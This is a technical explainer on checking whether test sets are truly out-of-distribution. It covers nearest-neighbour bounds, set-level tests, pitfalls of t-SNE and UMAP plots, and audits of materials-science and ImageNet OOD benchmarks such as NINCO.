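With n = 10,000 training points, the probability that a new draw from the training distribution falls within the test input's nearest-neighbour distance averages 1/10,001 and is below 0.0003 with 95% confidence. For the k-th neighbour, the average is k/(n + 1). Györfi, Pestov and colleagues (2026) use this result to bound prediction errors in *On k-nearest-neighbor regression in metric spaces*. A larger k makes the estimate more precise relative to its size. At k = 50, the average is 0.005 and the 95% limit is about 0.0062, or 1.24 times the average, compared with three times at k = 1.

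This distribution is the same for every test point, whether the point lies in the middle of the training data or far from it. The probability limit alone therefore does not measure how unusual the point is, so the researcher has to report the distance as well. A defensible statement would be: "With 95% confidence, at most 3 in 10,000 draws from the training distribution would land within 12 units of this test point, whereas half of the calibration items have a training item within 2 units."

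The statement is valid only if the encoder was not trained on these training items, because otherwise their embeddings do not behave like independent draws. The limit must be higher for the statement to hold for many test points at once. For 1,000 points, it is ln(20,000)/n, or about 0.001 with 10,000 training items.

These methods cannot prove that a test point is outside the support of the training distribution. Suppose the point is outside the support of a distribution P, and a second distribution draws from P with probability 0.999999 and otherwise from a tiny ball around the point. The point is inside the second distribution's support, but 99% of training sets of 10,000 draws from it would contain nothing from the ball. Those training sets look exactly like sets drawn from P. More data doesn't solve this, because the ball's probability could always be smaller.

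### What further assumptions allow

Researchers can draw conclusions about the support if they can rule out very thin regions of probability. Statisticians who estimate supports often assume standardness, which means that, for some fixed positive δ, every small ball centred on a point of the support has probability at least δ times its volume. Under this assumption, a test point in the support would probably have a training point near it, so a large enough ball around the test point that contains no training points is evidence that the test point is outside the support.

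For a uniform distribution on a square with sides of length 1, *On standardness* (Cholaquidis, Moreno and Pateiro-López, 2023) gives δ = 1/4, because a ball centred on a corner has only a quarter of its area inside the square. With 10,000 training points, a ball of radius 0.02 around any given point in the square has at least a 95% chance of containing one of them. If a test point chosen in advance is more than 0.02 from every training point, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that it is outside the square.

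In ten dimensions, only 1/1,024 of a ball centred on a corner lies inside the cube. The same calculation gives a radius of 0.81, which is most of the length of a side, so the check could rule out only points far outside the cube.

A related method, the Devroye–Wise estimator, estimates the support as the union of equal-radius balls around the training points. Its balls must be larger because it has to work for all points at once, and in the square they need a radius of at least 0.048. *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (2019) gives the estimator's error as proportional to (log n/n)^(1/d) for n training points in d dimensions, under conditions on the shape of the boundary, so halving the error in ten dimensions takes more than 1,000 times as much data.

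Cholaquidis and colleagues proved that no procedure can reliably decide from a sample whether the standardness assumption holds, even as the sample grows. If it holds, δ can be estimated, but the simple estimate is biased. For a uniform distribution on a disc of area 1, the estimate averaged 0.42 with 9,000 points, while the true value was 0.5. An underestimate is the safer error because it makes the required empty ball larger.

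Research on whether OOD detection is learnable has found similar limits. A problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough in-distribution data, gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error for every pair of distributions under consideration. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved several impossibility results, some of which apply even when in-distribution and OOD data do not overlap. They conclude that no detection algorithm will work universally.

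*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens this result. It shows that non-overlapping supports are not enough to make OOD detection learnable, even if the amount of data needed may vary from one distribution to another, because infinitely many pairs of distributions fit any finite sample. It also identifies assumptions that do make the problem learnable, such as a known gap τ between the two supports. With this gap, any test item within τ of a training item must be in-distribution, and as the training set grows, fewer in-distribution items lie farther than τ from every training item.

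Convexity also helps, mainly in showing that a point is inside the support. A convex support contains every point in the convex hull of the training data, so empty space in the hull is no longer a problem. A point outside the hull may still be inside the support. Garov and Chaudhuri describe a distribution on a disc with nearly all its probability on the rim. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon that misses almost the whole rim, and so almost all new draws. If the distribution instead has a density, which rules out such a rim, the hull's errors shrink to zero as the data grow. *The wrapping hull and a unified framework for volume estimation* (2017) notes that for convex supports no other estimate converges at a faster rate.

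| Assumption | What it allows |
|---|---|
| None beyond independent draws | An upper limit on the training distribution's probability near the test point |
| Every small ball centred in the support has probability at least δ times its volume, with δ known | A test point far enough from all training points is outside the support, with stated confidence |
| OOD data lie more than a known distance τ from the training support | A test point within τ of a training point is in-distribution |
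| The support is convex | A test point inside the convex hull of the training data is inside the support |

Each of these assumptions has to come from knowledge of how the data arose. For photographs or web text, any value for δ or τ seems hard to justify.

### Testing whole sets

Sometimes the claim is only that the test distribution differs from the training distribution. This is easier to establish than a claim about a single input, because small differences across many items can add up to strong evidence that the sets differ.

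One measure is maximum mean discrepancy, which OODBench uses. The researcher chooses a function that gives the similarity of two items, averages it over pairs, and computes:

MMD² = average similarity within the training set + average similarity within the test set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

MMD² is close to zero for two large sets from the same distribution. In the earlier example, 90% of training numbers fell below 1 and 90% of test numbers fell above it. If the similarity is 1 for two numbers on the same side of 1 and 0 otherwise, the average similarity is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 within each set and 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 between the sets. MMD² is therefore 0.82 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.18 = 1.28.

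For embeddings, a common similarity measure is exp(−distance²/2h²), with h set to the median distance between items. If h is far too small, every item resembles only itself and the test has little power to detect differences.

The held-out accuracy of a classifier like the Oracle, trained to tell the two sets apart, can also serve as the measure. With 1,000 held-out items, half from each set, guessing reaches 53% accuracy or more about 3% of the time, so higher accuracy is evidence of a difference. With 100,000 items, an accuracy of 50.3% is equally strong evidence, but a difference that small may not matter. The researcher should therefore report the accuracy as well as the p-value.

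A permutation test gives a p-value for any such measure. The researcher pools the two sets, randomly shuffles the labels "training" and "test", and recomputes the measure, repeating this B times. The p-value is (1 + number of shuffles with a value at least as large as the original value)/(B + 1), for the same reason as with conformal p-values. With a classifier, the researcher only needs to shuffle the labels of the held-out items.

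Jayawardana, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis-Driven Deep Learning for Out of Distribution Detection*, applied a permutation test to microscope images of 21 bacterial strains from five species. They described each image by several OOD scores, including its average distance to five nearest neighbours, and compared groups of 100 images using 3,000 shuffles. Most pairs of strains differed significantly, except when both strains were from the same species.

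Shuffling individual images assumes that the images are independent. The bacterial images were patches cut from whole slides, so differences between slides could also have produced low p-values. The lack of differences within species suggests that differences between slides were not the main cause.

Even an overwhelming difference between two sets does not prove that any particular test item is OOD. In the numbers example, the best classifier's p-value would be below 10⁻¹⁵⁰ with 1,000 held-out items, although every test number lies inside the training support. Similarly, in Jayawardana and colleagues' two-dimensional plots of their networks' features, most of the OOD images were close to in-distribution ones.

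The difference may also come from a minority of the test items. Suppose 10% of a test set is easy to recognise as foreign and the other 90% comes from the training distribution. The best classifier correctly labels all the training items and the foreign 10% of test items, for an accuracy of 55%. With 1,000 held-out items, the p-value would be about 0.0009, even though most of the test items are ordinary.

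A researcher can use the conformal p-values of individual test items to estimate how many are out-of-distribution. Items from the training distribution have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them exceed 0.5. Bates and colleagues use this to estimate the share of test items that come from the training distribution. For m test items and a cut-off of 0.5, their estimate is (1 + number of p-values above 0.5)/(0.5m). If 300 of 1,000 test items have p-values above 0.5, the estimate is 301/500, or about 60%. It tends to be too high, because some outliers also have high p-values. At least 40% of the items therefore appear to come from outside the training distribution, but the estimate cannot identify which ones.

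## Plotting embeddings and checking what the plot shows

A scatter plot of embeddings can suggest which test items differ from the training data, and how. But embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, and reducing them to two for a plot discards much of the information. A gap between training and test points may come from the reduction method rather than the data, and an overlap may hide a real difference.

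### What PCA, t-SNE and UMAP preserve

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most. A PCA plot shows each item's position along these two directions. If the axes are unscaled, two items can't be further apart in the plot than they are in the full space. A gap between the training and test items in such a plot therefore means that the full space has a gap at least as wide.

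Overlap in a PCA plot is much weaker evidence, because the two sets may differ in a direction the plot omits. For example, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) plots embeddings of 485,900 paragraphs from Simple English Wikipedia, and the first two components account for only 6.6% of the variance. In the paper's PCA plot of human genotypes, some groups overlap but are separate along the third component.

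The method called t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) tries to keep near neighbours together instead:

1. For each item i, it converts the distances d to all other items into similarities that sum to 1. The similarity of item j is exp(−d²/2σᵢ²) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the other items.
2. It chooses the width σᵢ separately for each item, so that every item has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, the perplexity.
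3. It averages the similarity of j to i with that of i to j.
4. It moves points around the plane until their similarities there, which are proportional to 1/(1 + distance²), match the original ones as closely as possible.

An item in a sparse region gets a larger width than one in a dense region, so the plot loses most of the information about density. Because each item's similarities sum to 1, even a very remote item has some neighbours that pull it towards them.

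UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) links each item to a chosen number of nearest neighbours, then pulls linked points together and pushes the others apart. A second setting, the minimum distance, controls how tightly points can pack. De Bodt and colleagues explain that UMAP produces more compact clusters than t-SNE because its attraction is stronger. With either method, the distance between two clusters on the plot is a poor measure of the distance between them in the data.

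Researchers often compare distances or densities in t-SNE and UMAP plots, although both methods represent them poorly. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers that used dimensionality-reduction plots. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31, often for these comparisons. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business frequently use such plots to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore data.

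### How a plot can invent a gap

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE plot unchanged. In step 1, adding C multiplies every term for item i by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), and this factor cancels in the division.

Suppose a dataset has two clusters. Each item is 1 unit from the others in its own cluster and 10 units from those in the other, so the squared distances are 1 and 100. Adding 10,000 to each squared distance gives a second dataset, with squared distances of 10,001 and 10,100 and distances of about 100.0 and 100.5. The other cluster is now only 0.5% further away than an item's own cluster, instead of ten times as far. Both datasets still have the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity.

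Something close to this happens in practice, because independent noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. t-SNE can then reveal clusters that the noise would otherwise obscure, but the plot doesn't show how small the difference between them is. A separate cluster of test points is therefore evidence that the test items' nearest neighbours are mostly one another, not that the training data are far away.

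Bergam and colleagues also altered real gene-activity data for 2,638 cells so that the clusters were barely separated, but the t-SNE plot looked almost the same as before. UMAP moved the clusters around but still showed them as distinct. On handwritten digits, *EmbedOR* (2025) found that UMAP drastically separated 4s from 1s and 7s from 1s, although many of these digits are easy to confuse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) reports that UMAP seemed to split a radio receiver's continuous activations into clusters that matched no meaningful change in the signal.

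Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, traced one cause of false gaps. They made a t-SNE plot of two overlapping clusters, held it fixed, and added a point that they moved in a straight line from one cluster's centre to the other's. Between 47% and 48% of the way across, the point's position on the plot jumped from one cluster to the other. Items that lie between two clusters therefore end up at the edge of one of them, which leaves an empty strip in the middle. Low perplexity also distorts the plot, by breaking a single cluster into many small ones.

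### How a plot can hide a difference

The same jump can hide out-of-distribution items. Liu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10's ten classes of objects and animals, then plotted its features for CIFAR-10 test images and photographs of textures. Some textures appeared inside compact clusters of deer, trucks and automobiles. In the original feature space, these textures resembled both CIFAR-10 images and other textures, but the plot did not show this. De Bodt and colleagues describe the same effect in genetics, where a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one population's cluster instead of between the two.

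Extreme outliers are also hard to see in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues proved that when the dataset is large, the gap between one point and all the others can't be much more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest of the plot, however far the original input is from the other data. In practice, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the ordinary ones.

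Jeon and colleagues still rate t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding outliers, citing a user study in which the two methods worked better than PCA. Both findings may be right, since people can do well with a plot when its outliers happen to be visible. But the proof and the fraud example matter more for verifying a test set, because they mean that a plot without isolated points is not evidence that every test item resembles the training data.

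Test items can also change how the training data look in the plot. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed the clusters clearly. Adding one point at the mean of the data destroyed the pattern. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the clusters are not too far apart, each original point is about 45 units (√2,000) from the mean but about 63 units (√4,000) from any other original point, so the new point becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. This case is unusual. In Liu and colleagues' tests on four datasets, removing one item typically moved the other points by only 3% to 7% of the plot's size. But a test set containing many generic items could disrupt the plot in a similar way to the added point.

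### A protocol for plotting a test set

These distortions suggest the following procedure:

1. Plot three groups: training items, test items, and as many held-out items from the training distribution as there are test items. The held-out items show where ordinary new inputs land. Draw the points in random order so that no group covers another.
2. Run PCA on the training items alone and project the other two groups onto the same plane. Report the share of variance that the plane captures. Also compute each item's distance from the plane, because an item can land in the middle of the plot while being far above it. By Pythagoras, the square of this distance is the item's squared distance from the training mean minus the squared distance visible on the plot.
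3. Fit t-SNE or UMAP to all three groups together. This allows unfamiliar test items to form their own cluster, but also allows them to alter the layout.
4. Fit UMAP to the training items alone, then place the other groups on the finished map. The test items can no longer alter the layout, but each has to land somewhere, usually near its closest training items even if those are far away. *Increasing the Generalization of Supervised Fabric Anomaly Detection Methods to Unseen Fabrics* used a variant, fitting UMAP to the test set of a large fabric dataset and then placing fabrics left out of training on that map.
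5. Repeat the plots with several random seeds and a range of perplexities or neighbourhood sizes. For t-SNE, Liu and colleagues provide a score for how sensitive each point is to tiny changes in its input. They recommend a perplexity near the value at which the highest scores stop falling quickly.
6. Check any visible gap in the original space, using nearest-neighbour distances and the held-out items as a baseline.

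A pattern that persists through step 5 is more credible. *Discovery of Sustainable Energy Materials Via the Machine‐Learned Material Space* reports that changing UMAP's settings altered the look of its plots but not its conclusions. But stability is not enough. The two datasets in the example above have the same t-SNE plots at every perplexity, so varying it would not reveal how close the clusters are.

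For step 6, the researcher can check what share of each test item's nearest neighbours are also test items. If a pool contains 9,000 training items and 1,000 test items, random mixing would make this share about 10%. A much higher share shows that the sets differ, and the distances show by how much. If the researcher used the plot to choose which group of test items to examine, they should confirm the difference on test items that were not in the plot, since almost any large set of points contains some group that looks unusual.

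### Unseen materials that were mostly familiar

*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* used plots to re-examine what its own test sets measured. The paper trained models to predict a material's formation energy, the energy released or absorbed when it forms from its elements. The data came from three databases of computed materials: JARVIS (76,000 entries), the Materials Project (146,000) and the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD, about a million).

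For each task, the researchers removed one group of materials from the training data and used it as the test set. A group could be all materials containing a certain element, all materials containing any element from one row or column of the periodic table, or all crystals with a certain type of symmetry. They skipped groups with fewer than 200 materials, which left more than 700 tasks. The models ranged from ensembles of decision trees to a language model given descriptions of crystals.

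By the usual standard, all these test sets were out-of-distribution, yet the models did well on most of them. The researchers measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average. In the Materials Project, the best model, a graph neural network called ALIGNN, had an R² above 0.95 on 85% of the tasks that left out one element. XGBoost, a much simpler ensemble of decision trees, did so on 68%. Tasks that left out a symmetry type were easier still, and ALIGNN exceeded 0.95 on every one that used space groups, the finest division. A slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into one with a different symmetry, so removing all cubic crystals leaves many near-copies in the training data, which helps explain the high scores.

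The clear failures were on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. Even for these elements, part of the error was systematic. ALIGNN overestimated the energies of oxygen compounds, but its predictions still had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values.

To explain the difference, the researchers separated two senses of out-of-distribution. A test set is statistically OOD if some attribute, such as which elements it contains, has a different distribution from the training data. It is representationally OOD if its items lie outside the region that the training data occupy in the model's representation. They tested for the second as follows:

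1. Take each material's embedding from the trained network. For tree models, use the numerical descriptors instead, after dropping highly correlated ones.
2. Reduce these to two dimensions with UMAP, using a neighbourhood of 50 and a minimum distance of 0.1.
3. Estimate the density of training points at each test point's position. Kernel density estimation does this by placing a small Gaussian bump on every training point and averaging the bumps' heights at the test point.
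4. Count the test point as inside the training domain if the density is above 0.001, and outside if it is below.

The main text gives results for five tasks:

| Left out of training | Database | Test materials inside the training domain | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | JARVIS | 76% | 24% |
| Oxygen | JARVIS | 13% | 87% |
| Hydrogen | OQMD | 13% | 87% |
| Structures with five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% | 8% |
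| Elements in the fifth row of the periodic table | Materials Project | 93% | 7% |

Predictions were more accurate for the oxygen compounds inside the domain, where R² was above 0.9, than for those outside it, where R² was close to 0.

If 92% of structures with five or more elements lie inside the training domain, as the fourth row of the table indicates, accurate predictions for them may be ordinary interpolation. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues had trained without such structures and presented the accurate predictions as an ability that emerged from scaling up deep learning. However, the learning curve lacked the sudden improvement that would justify calling the ability emergent.

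The effect of more training data differed too. For structures with five or more elements, error fell steadily as the training set grew, as it did for ordinary held-out materials. For fluorine compounds in the Materials Project, increasing the training set from 100 to 100,000 materials made the predictions worse. For hydrogen compounds in OQMD, the average error rose fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to a million. The errors were centred near zero with the smaller set, but the model increasingly overestimated the energies as the training set grew, apparently because it fitted the chemistry of materials without hydrogen more closely. Whether more data appears to improve OOD generalisation therefore depends on which of these test sets a researcher uses.

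### How much of the conclusion depends on the plot

The cutoff of 0.001 has no fixed meaning, because density is probability per unit of area and the units of a UMAP plot are arbitrary. If the training points are spread evenly over a square 20 units wide, the density is 1/400, or 0.0025, and the training points count as inside the domain. If the square is 40 units wide, the density is 1/1,600, or about 0.0006, and they count as outside. Each task has its own map, so the same cutoff can be stricter for some tasks than for others.

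The width of the Gaussian bumps also affects which materials count as outside the training domain. The researchers used the SciPy software library, whose default width depends on the number of points and their spread. For 76,000 points with the spread of the smaller square, the default is about 0.9 units. At that width, a tight, isolated cluster reaches a density of 0.001 at its centre only if it contains at least about 0.5% of the training points, or 380 materials. A test material identical to a training material in a smaller cluster would therefore count as outside the training domain. A better cutoff would be the density that, say, 95% of held-out materials from the training distribution exceed on the same map.

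Measuring density on the map is also unreliable because UMAP gives every item the same number of neighbours, which tends to even out differences in density. De Bodt and colleagues advise against any further computation on two-dimensional embeddings, because the results reflect the embedding's distortions as well as the data. The researchers don't state in the methods section whether they fitted UMAP to the training materials alone or to both sets, a choice that can change where an unfamiliar material lands. *Reliable machine learning deployment across domains in electrochemical energy storage materials* avoids the distortions of a two-dimensional map by estimating distance and density from ten nearest neighbours in the encoder's own space.

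The third weakness is that the embeddings mostly come from the model under test, which may lack the features that distinguish the new materials. The 92% therefore describes how ALIGNN represents the five-element structures, and an independent encoder might give a different figure. This weakness affects the result for the fifth row of the periodic table less, because that result uses fixed descriptors. In that task, average error tended to fall as density rose, but density was only loosely related to error for individual materials.

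None of this affects the learning curves, which the researchers computed only from prediction errors. More data made predictions worse for hydrogen and better for five-element structures. It remains uncertain whether this happened because the first group lies outside the training domain and the second inside it. ALIGNN's error was lower on the five-element structures than on ordinary held-out materials, which confirms that the test was easy but not that the structures resembled the training data. Comparing nearest-neighbour distances in the original embeddings with those of held-out materials would be a more direct test.

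The journal version of *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (*Communications Materials*, January 2025) reaches the same conclusions as the 2024 preprint, including that most OOD tests reflect interpolation and lead researchers to overestimate the benefits of scaling. The wording on performance in its abstract is slightly more cautious, with good results reported on "many" tasks rather than "most".

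### A plot backed by similarities in the original space

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that relies less on the plot. Three teams of experts wrote training data to align a language model with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. The data included 2,546 different prompts. The team leaders later wrote 150 new prompts for evaluation, and the question was how much these differed from the training prompts.

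The researchers made a t-SNE plot of the training prompts, in which prompts from the three teams occupied partly different regions. They then checked this pattern in the original 1,024 dimensions. On average, 79.6% of a prompt's ten nearest neighbours came from the same team, compared with 39.4% expected from random mixing. However, the silhouette score, which is 1 for completely separate groups and 0 for no separation, was only 0.04. The teams' prompts therefore had different emphases but no clear boundaries, which would have been hard to judge from the plot.

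In a joint t-SNE plot of the training and evaluation prompts, the evaluation prompts fell inside the regions that the training prompts occupied. t-SNE can produce this picture even when some items are unfamiliar, as the CIFAR-10 textures show. Sencar and colleagues therefore also measured the cosine similarity between each evaluation prompt and its nearest training prompt. Their encoder gives nearly all pairs of texts a high similarity, so they first subtracted the average training embedding from every embedding and rescaled the results to length 1. After this, random pairs of training prompts had a median similarity of about 0.

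The median similarity to the nearest training prompt was 0.45 for evaluation prompts and 0.50 for training prompts, each of which was compared with all the other training prompts. Sencar and colleagues conclude that the evaluation set consists largely of new questions on topics that the training data cover, and the numbers support this. The true difference between the two sets may be smaller, because one team wrote many versions of the same questions. That team's training prompts had a median of 0.72, which raised the overall training median, while its evaluation prompts had a median of 0.48, much like those of the other teams.

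Expert assessors preferred the model trained with the new example answers in 51.3% of judgements and the original model in 14.4%. This is evidence that the training carried over to new questions on familiar topics, but it doesn't show whether the training carries over to unfamiliar topics.

Medians can also hide individual matches, so the researchers read the prompts too. None of the evaluation prompts appeared word for word in the training data, but six closely rephrased a training prompt. Three assessors judged each of the 150 prompts, and 231 of their 450 judgements (51.3%) favoured the newly trained model. If all 18 judgements on the six rephrased prompts favoured that model, removing them would leave 213 out of 432, or 49.3%. The overlap could therefore account for at most two percentage points of the result.

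## Auditing test sets that are labelled out-of-distribution

Sencar and colleagues found the rephrased prompts in their test set by reading it. Researchers labelled many standard image test sets OOD without inspecting them, only because the images came from a different dataset than the training data. When researchers later inspected the images, they found that more than half in some sets showed objects from the training classes.

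### Why a new dataset or class name is not enough

Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, surveyed 63 papers published between 2015 and 2021. The most common practice was to label one dataset in-distribution and several others out-of-distribution (OOD). They argue that the dataset an image comes from does not determine whether the image is OOD. For a model trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, this practice would label ImageNet's "alp" and "mountain tent" as OOD, although Places365 contains "mountain" and "campsite". It would also label ImageNet's "bed" as OOD, although Places365 contains bedrooms and nearly every photograph of a bedroom shows a bed.

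Removing classes that appear in both lists helps only a little. Matching by name removed 32 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes but missed equivalents that differed by an underscore, spelling or word order. Recalcati and colleagues then compared the classes using WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, and marked 56, 90 or 140 ImageNet classes as familiar, depending on the threshold. When they judged the classes by hand and also counted objects usually found in a Places365 scene, the number rose to 356.

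These decisions affected which detector scored best. With name matching, a detector trained on the model's internal features had the highest AUROC, at 0.713, against 0.698 for one that used the model's largest raw output. On the hand-labelled benchmark, the raw-output detector scored higher than the feature-based one, at 0.759. That benchmark also included images from another scene dataset, so the labels may not explain the whole change. Recalcati and colleagues also suspect that they excused the network's mistakes in some of their labels, particularly on animals.

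### An audit procedure

An audit can follow six steps:

1. Write an inclusion rule before looking at the items. It should name the training data, say what makes an item familiar (a class, an appearance or both), and say what happens to unclear cases.
2. Compare the class lists by meaning. Look for synonyms and for classes that contain one another, and check definitions where the names are ambiguous.
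3. Draw a random sample from the test set and look for training classes anywhere in each image, including the background. Ideally, two people judge the same items independently and report how often they disagree.
4. Search for duplicates in the training data and in the in-distribution test set. Embeddings can produce a shortlist, which someone then checks by eye. Comparing files byte for byte misses copies saved with different compression.
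5. If the sample contains familiar items, check the whole test set, then remove or relabel them. Report how many items were familiar, new and unclear.
6. Rerun the evaluation and report the results before and after cleaning.

A sample of 400 images can reveal serious contamination but cannot show that a set is clean. Even if none of the 400 is familiar, up to about 0.75% of the set could still be familiar, by the 3/n rule.

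### Familiar objects in ImageNet's OOD test sets

In the best-known audit of this kind, *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of eleven test sets that researchers were using as OOD data for ImageNet models. They counted an image as OOD only if it showed no object from any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, even in the background, and they excluded unclear images from the count.

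Familiar images made up most of three sets: 59.5% of Places (a 50-category subset of Places365), 57.0% of Species (photographs of plants, animals and fungi) and 53.4% of SSB-easy (a set of other ImageNet categories). They made up between 20% and 42% of six more sets. Only OpenImage-O (4.9%) and a set of plants from the iNaturalist website (2.5%) had few familiar images.

The categories in Places were chosen to be absent from ImageNet, but "hayfield" shows ImageNet's "hay". Bitterwolf and colleagues call this kind of overlap categorical contamination. Incidental contamination occurs when the category is new but the image also shows a familiar object, such as a plate beside a table knife. Removing overlapping categories doesn't fix incidental contamination. An earlier team had dropped four such categories from Textures, a set of patterned surfaces, yet about 20% of the remaining images still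 showed ImageNet objects. Many of the images labelled "striped", for example, were of zebras.

This contamination made detectors, especially good ones, look worse than they were. One photograph showed oranges, which are an ImageNet class, with a flying fox, which is not. The evaluation counted an error when a strong image model confidently recognised the oranges, but a success when a weaker model guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence.

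Removing the familiar images from the Species sample lowered the false-positive rate (the share of supposedly OOD images accepted at the usual 95% threshold) by 25.6 percentage points for a confidence score and by 33.2 points for Mahalanobis distance, so the contamination had hidden part of the advantage of Mahalanobis distance. With the familiar images included, even a detector that rejected every truly new image and accepted the familiar 57% at the usual 95% rate would have a false-positive rate of 0.57 × 0.95, or about 54%.

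### How NINCO's images were checked

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a clean and difficult OOD set without looking at every image, because an automatic filter would have to solve the same problem that the set is meant to test. They built a replacement called NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. More than half of the classes came from the Species dataset, and others from food photographs, household objects and newly collected images.

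They first checked each candidate class against dictionary definitions, WordNet and biological classifications. An ImageNet label can contain several terms, and they excluded any candidate that fitted even one of those terms. For example, ImageNet's orangutan label includes the scientific name of the Bornean species but also the general word "orangutan", so Sumatran orangutans could not count as new. ImageNet also has a sea lion class, but northern elephant seals are not sea lions, so they could count as new.

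The three researchers then inspected every image themselves instead of hiring annotators. They removed an image if an ImageNet object was even partly visible, if they were unsure, or if the new object was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks. Because 1,000 classes are too many to remember, the screen showed the five that an image model ranked most likely. This is practical, but it may let some ImageNet objects through, because a person is more likely to overlook an object that is not among the model's suggestions.

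NINCO is clean relative to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but not necessarily relative to a model's pretraining data. Several of the models that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes a fur seal class, and one NINCO class is the Galápagos fur seal. The best detector, which used such a model, classified 98% of the Galápagos fur seal images as in-distribution, apparently because they resemble ImageNet's sea lions. A classifier trained on ImageNet-21K labelled 92% of them as fur seals. Whether these images count as out-of-distribution therefore depends on whether the claim covers pretraining data. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether ImageNet-21K pretraining helped more on the classes that overlap with it, and found no substantial difference.

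### A duplicate photograph and a weak nearest-neighbour test

In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (July 2026) examined the four sets traditionally used as clearly OOD for ImageNet: iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. They found the same photograph of an igloo in both Places and ImageNet's validation set. The two files differ only in compression, and 72.9% of their colour values are identical. An evaluation that uses both sets counts one copy as in-distribution and the other as OOD, so a detector that relies on the picture's content must misclassify one of them.

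They then tested whether such closeness went beyond a few selected pairs:

1. They split ImageNet's 50 validation images per class into two halves, which gave a reference gallery of 25,000 images and 25,000 held-out images.
2. They embedded these images, and 5,000 from each OOD set, with a CLIP model.
3. For each held-out or OOD image, they found the highest cosine similarity to any image in the gallery.
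4. They set the threshold so that 95% of the held-out ImageNet images passed.

Between 93.7% and 99.3% of the images in each OOD set also passed. The highest of these pass rates exceeds the rate for ImageNet's own held-out images.

De la Jara and colleagues describe the test as a diagnostic of visual domain, not an estimate of how many duplicates exist, and they do not claim that the datasets are indistinguishable. The result also doesn't mean that over 90% of the images show ImageNet classes, since the hand inspection found that only 2.5% of the iNaturalist images do. A gallery covering 1,000 classes may contain something broadly similar to almost any photograph. Running the same test on medical scans or line drawings would show whether it can detect any shift.

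After this audit, they switched to OpenOOD v1.5, a newer version of the benchmark suite that drops SUN and Places and adds NINCO, OpenImage-O and SSB-hard. But v1.5 keeps Textures, and Bitterwolf and colleagues had found ImageNet objects in 25.6% of the original Textures images and 41.6% of the SSB-hard images. The new version therefore needs its own audit before its test sets can be treated as out-of-distribution.

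### New class or new appearance

All these counts depend on the inclusion rule. Under the rule used for NINCO, a sketch of a zebra is in-distribution for ImageNet, because zebras are a training class. Someone testing whether a model trained on photographs can handle drawings would call the same sketch OOD. (Test sets of sketches and paintings often mix styles, so their names don't settle the appearance of each item either.)

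Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, propose to decide such cases by the distinctions that the training labels require. If each training class is a Gaussian cluster, their semantic difference space contains all the directions that can be built from the differences between the cluster centres. They prove, under some assumptions about training, that a linear classifier ends up ignoring every direction perpendicular to this space. A new class that differs from a training class only in the ignored directions therefore produces the same outputs as that class.

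One experiment used four training classes centred on (±2, ±2, 2, 2), which differ only in the first two coordinates. A new class centred on (2, 2, −2, −2) is far from all four, but three detection methods had AUROCs of about 0.50 on it, no better than guessing. Moving the centre to (0, 2, −2, −2) raised the AUROCs to between 0.74 and 0.80. The theory that this experiment confirmed needs stronger assumptions for nonlinear models, including that the inputs are independent of one another.

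Long and colleagues found a similar result with photographs of dogs. They trained networks on 100 breeds and tested whether 15 detection methods could detect 26 other breeds. When the training labels merged all the breeds into one "dog" class, AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.53. When each breed had its own label, 13 of the 15 methods exceeded 0.70. Long and colleagues conclude that an unseen breed is a fair OOD test for a model trained on ImageNet, which has labels for many breeds, but not for one trained on CIFAR-10, which has a single dog class.

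That rule makes sense for benchmarking detectors, which cannot respond to features that the model has discarded, but it is less suitable for verifying that a test input is new. The 26 breeds were absent from the training labels in both experiments, and only the model's ability to detect them changed. For a claim about generalisation, the researcher should record separately whether the class is new and whether the appearance is new, regardless of whether the model can detect either.

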